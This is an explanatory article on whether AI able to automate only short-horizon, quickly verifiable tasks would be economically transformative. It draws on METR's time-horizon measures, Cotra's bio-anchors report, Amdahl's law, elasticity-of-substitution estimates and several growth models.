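# Whether automating only short-horizon tasks would be economically transformative

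## Short-horizon tasks, long-horizon work and what would count as transformative

Economists and AI forecasters study how much an economy gains when machines take over part of its work. One version of the question concerns AI that can do only work whose results people can check quickly. At a company that makes kitchen appliances, for example, this AI could answer customer calls, write and test the software in the ovens, reconcile invoices and book freight. People would still decide which appliance to develop for sale in three years, whom to put in charge of engineering, whether to build a second plant, and which research on heating elements to fund. Nobody would know for years whether they chose well. If every company, laboratory and government office worked this way, the world economy might grow explosively and research might run many times faster, or the work left to people might keep both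 close to their present pace.

A *short-horizon task* is one whose success people can judge within minutes, hours or a few days of its completion. *Long-horizon work* is work whose success shows only after months or years, such as strategy, management and choosing what to research. The distinction matters because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

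### Three meanings of "horizon"

Forecasters use the word "horizon" for several different quantities, and arguments about AI go wrong when one of them stands in for another.

One sense of "horizon" concerns training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, relied on the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to it helped. It is measured in subjective seconds, each roughly the experience a person would get through in a second. A model that predicts the next word of a text has an effective horizon of about one subjective second, because the next word shows whether the change helped. A model that learns to run a business might have to run a simulated one for subjective years. The length of the whole activity is a poor guide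 to the effective horizon. A game of Dota, a team battle game, takes about twenty minutes, yet OpenAI's Dota program reached strong play with an effective horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy. Subjective time can also pass much faster than clock time. Cotra imagined a model that works for a few subjective years on proving a theorem in only hours of clock time.

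METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out a particular kind of file from four names takes a person three seconds; rewriting a trading simulator to run far faster takes eight hours. The researchers ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

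p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. So h, the agent's *time horizon*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The people whose times are used resemble new hires or freelancers, who lack the background an employee would bring. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also perform very unevenly on tasks of about that length. On tasks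 of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The most important factor for the appliance maker is how much calendar time passes before anyone can tell whether a decision or a piece of work was good. This delay separates short-horizon tasks from long-horizon work. We can learn almost nothing about it from METR's 2025 figures, because Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that a computer could score automatically. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that time horizons have since reached about a working week. Even a year-long horizon on automatically scored tasks would not show how well the same agent performs on work that nobody can grade until much later. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also warns against assuming that people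 can hand over every task shorter than an AI's time horizon. Some tasks that are hard to check, and where errors have serious consequences, are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

A program that takes a person a week to write may come with tests that run in seconds. Its working time is long and its feedback delay close to nothing. The gap can become enormous: in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. Hiring runs the other way. A manager may take one minute to choose between two finalists for head of engineering, and the company may need three years to find out whether the choice was right. Effective horizon length can depart from both. A model that learns to imitate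 experienced recruiters gets a verdict on every choice at once, from how closely it matched theirs, so its training horizon is short although the real outcome lies years away. (It would also copy whatever the recruiters get wrong.)

The same piece of work can produce feedback at two different times. A developer can learn this afternoon whether oven software passes its tests, but the company won't learn until next year whether customers wanted the feature. Dividing a company's work into short-horizon and long-horizon parts will therefore often mean splitting a single job.

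### Cotra's case for and against short-horizon models

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. To do so, she had to decide how capable a model trained with short horizons could become.

She thought models trained on short-horizon problems, with methods much like those of 2020, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labor, whether measured by hours, wages or value added. Her most detailed example was customer service. A developer trains a model on general text until it writes sensible English, then trains it further to predict what human agents said in recorded calls. The model then takes live calls, with a person ready to step in, and the developer uses ratings from customers and supervisors to improve it further. The effective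 horizon is at most the few minutes a call lasts. It is probably much shorter, because most of what the model must learn is how to produce sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

Routine code is similar, because a developer can score it by whether it runs, whether it passes tests and what reviewers think of it. Cotra also listed scheduling and bookings, copy-editing, hunting for citations, and fiddly factory work such as folding and gluing. All of this work comes in short, fairly repetitive chunks for which someone can define clear training data or a clear training environment. Cotra set the 5% as a lower bound in July 2020, when, by her description, code-completion models were only a little useful for routine programming.

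A tenfold acceleration of economic growth is a much higher bar than 5% of labor. Cotra saw two broad ways a model could cause this. It could automate enough kinds of jobs that large parts of the economy moved at the speed of AI workers. Or it could speed up research on other powerful technologies by much more than ten times, so that one of them raised growth within a few years. Both seemed to her to require a model that learns unfamiliar things about as efficiently as a person does. A model that can replace any given worker has to learn new skills on the job, and an automated scientist has to absorb new ideas faster than human colleagues could explain them.

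The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which nudges a model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, learns far less efficiently than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft play, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading. Cotra doubted that researchers would write a far better learning algorithm by hand. She expected them to resort to meta-learning, which uses the slow algorithm to find a model that has a faster way of learning inside it. Meta-learning brings in long horizons because testing whether a small change made a model better at mastering hard skills requires watching it master one. Natural selection, which gave animals their ability to learn, needed something like a generation for each such test, and generations lasted months or years. Cotra took that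 length of time as the "naive" default for the effective horizon length of a transformative model.

The cost of a long horizon follows from her formula for training computation:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The remaining part, K × P^α, is the number of horizon-length samples of experience the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters, P. Cotra's worked example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. She set H at one hour, F at 10^11 operations per subjective second and P at a minimum of about three billion. With her values for K (1,700) and α (0.8), such a model needs about 65 billion hour-long samples, or roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which she priced at $200 million. The computation is proportional to H, so if the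 skill took a thousand hours to learn instead of one, training would cost a thousand times as much.

Cotra called the value of H for a transformative model her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the possible values into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale and gave each a probability.

| Band | Effective horizon length | Middle of the band | Median training computation (operations) | Weight |
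|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

(The draft gives 8.8 hours as the lower edge of the long band, apparently by mistake, since that figure fits neither the equal widths nor the one-year midpoint.) Cotra gave another 25% to estimates that start from the human genome, a human lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution, and 10% to the chance that training would take more computation than any of these approaches implied. The supply side of the forecast is out of date, because Cotra underestimated how fast effective computation would grow each year, according to a finding quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. That error affects when a given training run becomes affordable, but not the argument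 about horizons.

Cotra's weights concern the cost of training a transformative model, so the 50% total for the short and medium bands is not an estimate of the chance that AI confined to quickly checkable work would transform the economy. A model can train on short problems and still be able to plan years ahead, and Cotra listed several ways that might happen. In the appliance company case, by contrast, the limit is on what the AI can do, however its developers trained it.

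Her case for long horizons also depends on her having asked what a single model would need to have a transformative impact *on its own*. She allowed that people might make up for a model's weaknesses and still get enough value from it to count as transformative. By 2022 she had moved further in that direction, and thought that automating most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering might be enough, without human-like efficiency in learning. If people supply the long-horizon judgment, the dispute is much more about economics than about how models learn, because it then depends on how much machine work a limited supply of human judgment can guide.

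### How much faster counts as transformative

Cotra defines transformative AI only by its effects. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she described it as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and more precisely as software that makes growth ten times faster. An economy that doubles every 25 years would then double every two and a half. Her definition does not specify whether the software is one program or thousands of specialized ones working together.

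In *Forecasting transformative AI* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky instead uses a test that centers on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. AI limited to short-horizon tasks would not meet this test, because those activities include long-horizon ones such as choosing what to research. Cotra's test is more useful here because it leaves open whether such AI would be transformative.

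A lower bar is an ordinary technology boost, which raises annual growth by about one percentage point, as one might hope a successful general-purpose technology would. For a world economy growing at 3% a year, that shortens the doubling time from about 23 years to about 18. Governments would welcome this, but people wouldn't compare it to the industrial revolution. Tenfold acceleration would raise world growth from 3% to about 30%. *Explosive growth* means growth of roughly 30% a year or more, whatever the starting point. The two higher bars are nearly the same for the world, but a country growing at 2% could speed up tenfold and reach only 20%.

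How long the faster growth lasts also matters. Economists distinguish a *level gain*, a one-time rise in output, from a lasting rise in the growth rate, which puts output further above its old path every year. Suppose AI took over 5% of all labor at no cost, and the people it freed moved into the remaining work and were just as productive there. Output would rise by about 5%, and growth would then return to its old pace.

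A one-time gain in the level of output can look like a lasting rise in the growth rate while it is happening. If AI eventually makes the economy 20% larger and firms take ten years to adopt it, growth will be almost two percentage points higher for a decade and then drop back. A one-time doubling of output over two and a half years would look like explosive growth while it lasted. The distinction is less clear for research, because a one-time rise in the amount of research can raise the growth rate of everything that depends on new ideas, at least for a while. AI that never gets past short-horizon tasks might therefore have a larger economic effect by increasing research than by automating work such as call centers.

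### Complements and substitutes

The size of the level gain depends on whether the automated tasks are *complements* to the remaining tasks or *substitutes* for them. An oven's door and heating element are complements. If doors become free, the factory saves the price of a door, but it still cannot ship more ovens than it has heating elements. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes. If electric ovens become cheap enough, customers switch to them and lose little by giving up gas.

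Most pairs of tasks lie somewhere between these cases, and the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures where. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, and firms respond by using about 5% more of it relative to the other, then σ is about 0.5. The firms use more of the cheaper task but spend a smaller share of their budget on it. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarce one increasingly limits output. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, and firms spend a larger share of their budget on the one that has become cheaper.

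Most human labor in 1500 was farm work, and machines have since taken over most of it, as Cotra pointed out in a footnote to her 5% estimate. People spent more of their income on other things rather than on vastly more food, and workers moved into producing those things. Cotra used this example to argue that automating a given share of today's labor should reduce employment by much less than that share, because new technology creates work that complements it.

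A *bottleneck task*, which some economists call a weak link, is one that production requires and that improves more slowly than the tasks around it. At the appliance company, the most likely bottleneck is deciding what to sell in three years. If good software and good product decisions are complements, better and cheaper software makes each oven a little cheaper but doesn't improve the choice of which oven to make. If the company can instead build twenty cheap versions, sell them all and keep the one people buy, then quick work substitutes for slow judgment, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher than the organization chart would suggest.

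## How the work left to people limits the gain

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s some computer designers wanted to build faster machines by connecting many processors to share the work. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that part of every job has to be done in sequence, and extra processors cannot speed up that part. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", the work of managing data. Amdahl thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it by two thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the machine to running five to seven times faster, however many processors worked on the rest.

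Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but engineers have since turned its argument into a formula known as Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of the work that does not speed up, and suppose the rest goes a times faster. A job that used to take one hour now takes s + (1−s)/a hours, so the total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1−s)/a)

Suppose a product launch at the appliance company takes 1,000 hours of work, and 200 of those hours are long-horizon work, such as deciding what to build. Then s is 0.2. If AI makes the other 800 hours ten times faster, they shrink to 80. The launch now takes 280 hours, and the company can do about 3.6 times as much with the same staff. Even if AI did its part instantly, the launch would still take 200 hours, so the company could never do more than five times as much.

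AI that is a hundred times faster than people already brings the gain to 4.8, and all further progress on the short tasks can add only another 0.2. If the company instead made its long-horizon decisions in 100 hours, the ceiling would double to ten. Amdahl similarly concluded that effort spent on parallel processing in computers is wasted unless sequential processing gets faster by nearly as much.

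### When tasks can partly replace one another

Amdahl's law assumes fixed proportions, so every launch needs its 200 hours of judgment however cheap everything else becomes. But companies can usually substitute some of one kind of work for another. If software and market tests cost almost nothing, the appliance maker can test more designs and spend less time debating each one.

Economists describe such trades with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function, which assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, stays the same however far the proportions shift. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out what this implies for a worker whom AI speeds up on some tasks. In the notation used here, with s as the share of time that AI leaves alone, total output rises by a factor of

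U = [(1−s)a^(σ−1) + s]^(1/(σ−1))

The formula follows from how people divide their time. Suppose that the amount of short-horizon work done rises by a factor x, and the amount of long-horizon work by a factor z. With a constant σ, total output rises by

[(1−s)x^ρ + s × z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The old shares of time serve as weights because people who divided their time sensibly had already made an extra hour equally valuable in both kinds of work. Once AI arrives, they devote a new share of their time, t, to long-horizon work. This makes z equal to t/s, and x equal to a(1−t)/(1−s). They keep moving until an extra hour is again worth the same in either place, which happens when

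t/(1−t) = [s/(1−s)] × a^(1−σ)

Putting this value of t back into the expression for total output gives U.

With s at 0.2, a at 10 and σ at 0.5, people go from spending 20% of their time on long-horizon work to spending 44%. They get 2.2 times as much long-horizon work done and seven times as much short-horizon work, and total output grows to 4.9 times its original level.

As σ approaches zero, both exponents in the formula for U approach −1, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, U approaches a^(1−s), which in the example is 10^0.8, or 6.3. For any σ below 1, the term with a in it shrinks toward zero as AI gets faster, so U approaches a ceiling of s^(1/(σ−1)). When σ is 1 or more, U has no ceiling.

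| Speed-up of the short tasks (a), with s = 0.2 | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 39.8 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 25 | No ceiling |

When AI doubles the speed of the short tasks, σ hardly matters. At a hundredfold speed-up, the gain could be about five times or about forty, depending on σ. The share of work left to people, s, matters just as much. At σ = 0.5, the gain can't exceed 25 times if people keep a fifth of the work, 100 times if they keep a tenth, and four times if they keep half. So once AI is very good at short-horizon tasks, the size of the gain depends more on σ and s than on how much better AI gets, unless σ is close to 1 or higher.

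These ceilings are level gains, but a quick climb to one of them would still look like explosive growth while it lasted. At 30% a year, an economy needs about six years to expand fivefold and about twelve to expand 25-fold. (The growth models in the next section let the automated share and the stock of ideas change over time.)

The formula also assumes that people freed from short-horizon tasks are as good at long-horizon work as those already doing it. An invoice clerk may not be good at judging which oven will sell in three years. If nobody can move to long-horizon work, the 25-fold ceiling at σ = 0.5 drops to fivefold. With σ near zero, the gain disappears, because the company has no more long-horizon work than before and cannot use more of anything else.

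The values of a and s are hard to estimate because people change what they do once AI speeds up some of their work. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code changes, so the engineer now writes eight of them and still writes four documents. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without it, a gain of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the true gain in value lies between these figures.

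The gap between the two figures grows with the speed-up. Cunningham describes getting through 16 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, but much of that work is fact checks, literature reviews and charts that Cunningham would otherwise have skipped. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Treating the speed-up on such tasks as the value of AI overstates the gain.

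The share s has to come from data that predate AI, since the shares shift once AI arrives. The August 2026 essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that estimates based on how people currently divide their time also don't measure the minimum human work a job requires. For example, some of the hours managers now spend on strategy may be unnecessary.

### Baumol's cost disease

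The same limit appears in prices. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, what the slow ones produce gets steadily more expensive relative to what the fast ones produce. A piano teacher still needs an hour to give an hour's lesson, as in 1960. But the teacher could take a job in an industry where productivity and wages have risen, so the price of a lesson must rise enough to keep people teaching. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Despite the higher price of lessons, people in such an economy can afford more lessons and more televisions than before.

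The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the effect with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction. Essays can't replace buildings, so construction takes up a growing part of the economy, and total output may only double. Amdahl's law gives that result if construction was initially about half the work.

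In the appliance company, the counterpart of construction is long-horizon judgment, such as deciding what to make. With σ at 0.5 and short tasks ten times faster, judgment rises from 20% of the company's labor costs to 44%. With unlimited AI, software, bookkeeping and customer service would be abundant and almost free, and judgment's share would approach 100%. If σ were 1, its share would stay at 20% in both cases.

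The Gradient cites work by the economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who use Baumol's argument to explain why televisions and food have become cheap while health care and education take up more of people's income. This pattern suggests that σ between those sectors is below 1 but doesn't prove it, because people may also want to spend a larger share of their income on health care as they get richer, whatever its price.

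Computers give a more direct test. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

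But the share going to computers fell surprisingly little. Suppose computing became a hundred times cheaper after 2000. With a constant σ of 0.3, the share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.2%. The actual drop, to 3.0%, implies a σ of about 0.9. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can offset the fall in the share by giving machines tasks that people used to do. This would explain how the share stayed nearly steady despite a low σ between tasks, but firms can do the same with AI only until they run out of short-horizon tasks to give it.

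### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists have studied substitution between capital and labor more than any other kind. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of its elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two common choices of method. If people still do a fifth of the work, an elasticity of 0.9 caps output at nearly ten million times its current level, which is no limit in practice, while an elasticity of 0.3 caps it at ten times.

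Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They also cite recent studies that estimate the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.5 and at 0.5 to 0.7, and they treat all such estimates as upper bounds on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use them more for tasks that machines already do and also shift additional tasks from people to machines. An estimate for capital and labor includes both responses, while σ includes only the first. This is a good reason to expect a low σ, but it does not determine the exact value. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in a January 2026 draft but had switched to 0.3 by March, which lowers the ceiling in the example from 25 to ten.

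In another meta-analysis, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues found an average reported elasticity of substitution between the two of 1.9. Their corrections reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States. Skilled work is not always long-horizon, since a surgeon learns quickly whether the bleeding has stopped. But comparing people with different abilities is closer to the appliance company's problem than comparing workers with machines.

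The most direct evidence on AI comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to autonomous agents, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The paper's model of software production fits this pattern with an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that has to follow it.

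This is strong evidence of a bottleneck in software work today. But much of the human effort in the model goes into reviewing and combining code, and a reviewer can often tell within hours whether a change works, so AI that did every short-horizon task would also do much of the reviewing. Line counts may also exaggerate how much useful work AI added. Kwa (2026) infers a higher elasticity, at least 0.5, between coding and the rest of a researcher's job at Anthropic.

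How researchers define the inputs can completely change the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between researchers and computing power at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they measured computing power directly, they got 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments each company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got an estimate indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, and for most of these Whitfill and Wu had to guess the split between research and training.

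None of these studies measures σ between short-horizon tasks and long-horizon work. Together they suggest a value below 1, and several suggest 0.5 or less. If σ is 0.5 or less and a fifth of the work is left to people, the eventual gain is between five and 25 times.

### Why the elasticity may not stay fixed

Economists estimate σ from small changes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold in the data behind these estimates. A forecast about AI may need to extend them by a factor of a hundred or more. In the table above, making short tasks twice as fast gives a total gain of 1.67 if σ is near zero and 1.74 if it is 1, a difference that ordinary errors in the data could easily hide. At a hundredfold speed-up, the gain if σ is 1 is more than eight times the gain if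 it is near zero. Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant elasticity for large time savings, and recommends tracing how much time people spend on a task at each level of speed.

The elasticity could rise because people redesign products and processes to need less of whatever is scarce. The best evidence comes from energy. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that American firms could hardly replace energy with machines or labor in the short run, since a factory with an inefficient furnace has to keep buying fuel for it. But after the oil shocks of the 1970s, energy-saving technology improved rapidly, and energy became much easier to replace over the long run. Their later model of natural resources in general, in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), produces fairly stable long-run shares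 of spending, roughly what an elasticity of 1 would produce.

Forethought applies this idea to AI research, where computing power is the scarce input. Its author guesses that the long-run elasticity between computing power and mental work is between about 0.83 and 1. If σ between short-horizon tasks and long-horizon work were also 0.83, and people kept a fifth of the work, the ceiling on the gain would be about 13,000 times, which is too high to limit much over the long run.

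The appliance company could reduce the judgment it needs in similar ways. It could build ovens from interchangeable parts, so that a bad decision about one part doesn't ruin the whole product, or rent factory space by the month instead of committing to a new plant. It could also spread each decision over more output, because choosing a design takes about as much thought for ten million ovens as for ten thousand. Computer designers avoided much of Amdahl's limit in this way. In a note on a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel explains that larger problems can make the sequential part negligible, so that very large numbers of processors work efficiently. But a household needs only one oven, and a company that grows by adding products has to make new decisions about each one.

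The elasticity can also fall as the change gets larger, because firms make the easiest substitutions first and the remaining work may have no substitute. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, perhaps because people had no more time to try them.

It is also unclear how quickly redesign could raise the elasticity. Forethought's author expects that fast-thinking AI could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. That argument is weaker for AI that can do only short-horizon tasks, because reorganizing a company is long-horizon work. Managers have to decide which products to standardize, which plants to close and whom to put in charge, and they may not know for years whether they were right. AI could draft reorganization plans quickly, but people would still have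 to choose one and wait for the results.

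## What growth models predict when some tasks are never automated

A ceiling on output doesn't hold growth back much until the economy gets close to it. A fivefold gain in output over ten years means growth of about 17% a year, but over 50 years it means only about 3%. For a 25-fold gain, the figures are 38% and just under 7%. Whether AI that never does long-horizon work causes explosive growth before output nears the ceiling therefore depends on how fast firms automate short tasks and how fast the machines improve. Economists build growth models to estimate these two rates.

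### Tasks that are essential and hard to improve

Much of the later work builds on a model that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In their model, production requires many complementary tasks, and machines take over more of them at an assumed pace. They concluded that long-run growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good the economy becomes at everything else. Jones and Tonetti note that the model still allows explosive growth if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

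Automation in such a model has two opposite effects. Workers move into the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labor, while capital is spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets less of it. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu later added machines that improve over time. Better machines lower capital's share of income, because firms spend less on what has become cheaper, while automating more tasks raises it. If these effects roughly cancel out, growth can stay steady while machines take over more work. That may be why income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, engines and computers.

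Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of America's past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines at the point where both cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. They write growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, as

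TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most about −0.1% a year for American private business from 1950 to 2023. Over that period, capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying these two figures and adding the baseline gives roughly the 1.2% a year by which TFP grew.

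They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical pace on the tasks they already did. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if σ is 0.3, and 57% if σ is 0.1. As those machines became better and cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, and further improvements to them would have hardly mattered. Capital's actual share in 2023 was 42%.

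AI that could do only short-horizon tasks would eventually put the economy in a similar position. Automation would first make a large jump, but once AI had taken over all the short tasks, each further improvement in AI would add less than the one before.

The 87% depends on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. It estimated that the automated share of private business was a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

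### Forecasts of a slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added the production of ideas to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and a fixed share of that output funds more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up both.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March version, they lowered the 2060 gain to 13% and projected that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. They assumed that automation would continue roughly as it has in private business since 1950.

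Jones and Tonetti forecast growth under three assumptions: 3% of tasks are never automated, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while the permanent 3% eventually drags growth down to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at the tasks they keep. That is well below today's growth. In this model, then, the pace at which machines take over the other tasks matters a lot to most people now alive, and a permanent human bottleneck matters little.

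A second forecast assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a newer run in which growth reaches 13%. Neither run reaches 30% by 2040.

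Whether growth eventually runs away in the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1−σ)] / g

Here h is how much people improve each year, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate. If Φ is above 1, each round of automation leads to a larger one, and growth explodes even if the population doesn't grow. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, g at 3% and σ at 0.3, Φ is just below 1. Using the computer industry's x of about 4% instead raises Φ to 2.

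At σ = 0.5, the value in the January draft, the private business figure would be about 1.3. The forecast is therefore close to a dividing line, and a change in σ well within the range of published estimates is enough to move it across. Even below the line, growth in the March version climbs toward 19% a year, but takes far longer than a century to get there.

### A fast climb to a ceiling

In other models, automation happens much faster. In Davidson's 2023 model, the share of tasks AI can do depends on how much computation developers have put into the largest training run so far. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks, until it can do all of them. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reruns this model with a ceiling on the share of tasks AI can ever do. Automation proceeds as before until it reaches the ceiling, then stops.

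| Most tasks AI can ever do | Double-digit growth begins | Double-digit growth ends | Peak growth of world output, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | Never | 85% |
| 95% | 2037 | 2084 | 71% |
| 90% | 2038 | 2072 | 60% |
| 80% | 2038 | 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 | 2048 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 | 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | Never | Not applicable | 6% |

If at most 80% of tasks can be automated, world output grows by at least 10% a year for about 14 years, reaching at least 3.8 times its initial level. Growth then falls back toward the pace of the slowest essential task. If the ceiling is 60%, growth peaks at 23% a year, short of the tenfold acceleration that counts as transformative here. In this model, partial automation becomes transformative for a few years at some ceiling between 60% and 80%, so the result depends heavily on how much work is short-horizon.

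The same rerun also includes a less strict limit, in which AI eventually automates the hardest tasks but needs far more computation to do so. If 30% of tasks need up to a million times more computation, growth peaks at 35%, and full automation comes 12 years after double-digit growth begins.

These forecasts assume that firms adopt what AI can do much faster than Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do. In Davidson's model, AI does a task soon after a large enough training run makes it possible. A law firm could perhaps switch to a better model overnight, but the appliance company would still have to buy robots, rebuild its assembly line and persuade its insurer. The start dates also depend on guesses about how much computation it takes to automate tasks. The table is most useful for comparing ceilings, and the dates deserve little weight.

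### Machines that build machines

The research group Epoch AI, which developed a growth model called GATE, also appears on Jones and Tonetti's list of those who find that automating both goods and ideas could cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, separate the two. They start with an economy in which machines can replace people completely in production:

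output = A × machines + B × people

A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Machines can therefore multiply like a population, so the economy grows quickly even if technology doesn't improve. If A also rises, the growth rate increases every year.

Even with scarce land and minerals, growth could be much faster if people were no longer needed for production. If natural resources earn 5% of income and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else is 1, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress. The multiple is about 1.5 when people are still needed and capital earns a third of income.

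Trammell and Korinek's result holds only if machines are good substitutes for people (σ above 1). AI limited to short-horizon tasks meets this condition only if the economy can expand without more long-horizon work. A factory that builds copies of itself to a fixed design comes closest to meeting it, because people make the difficult decisions once and the copies need few new ones.

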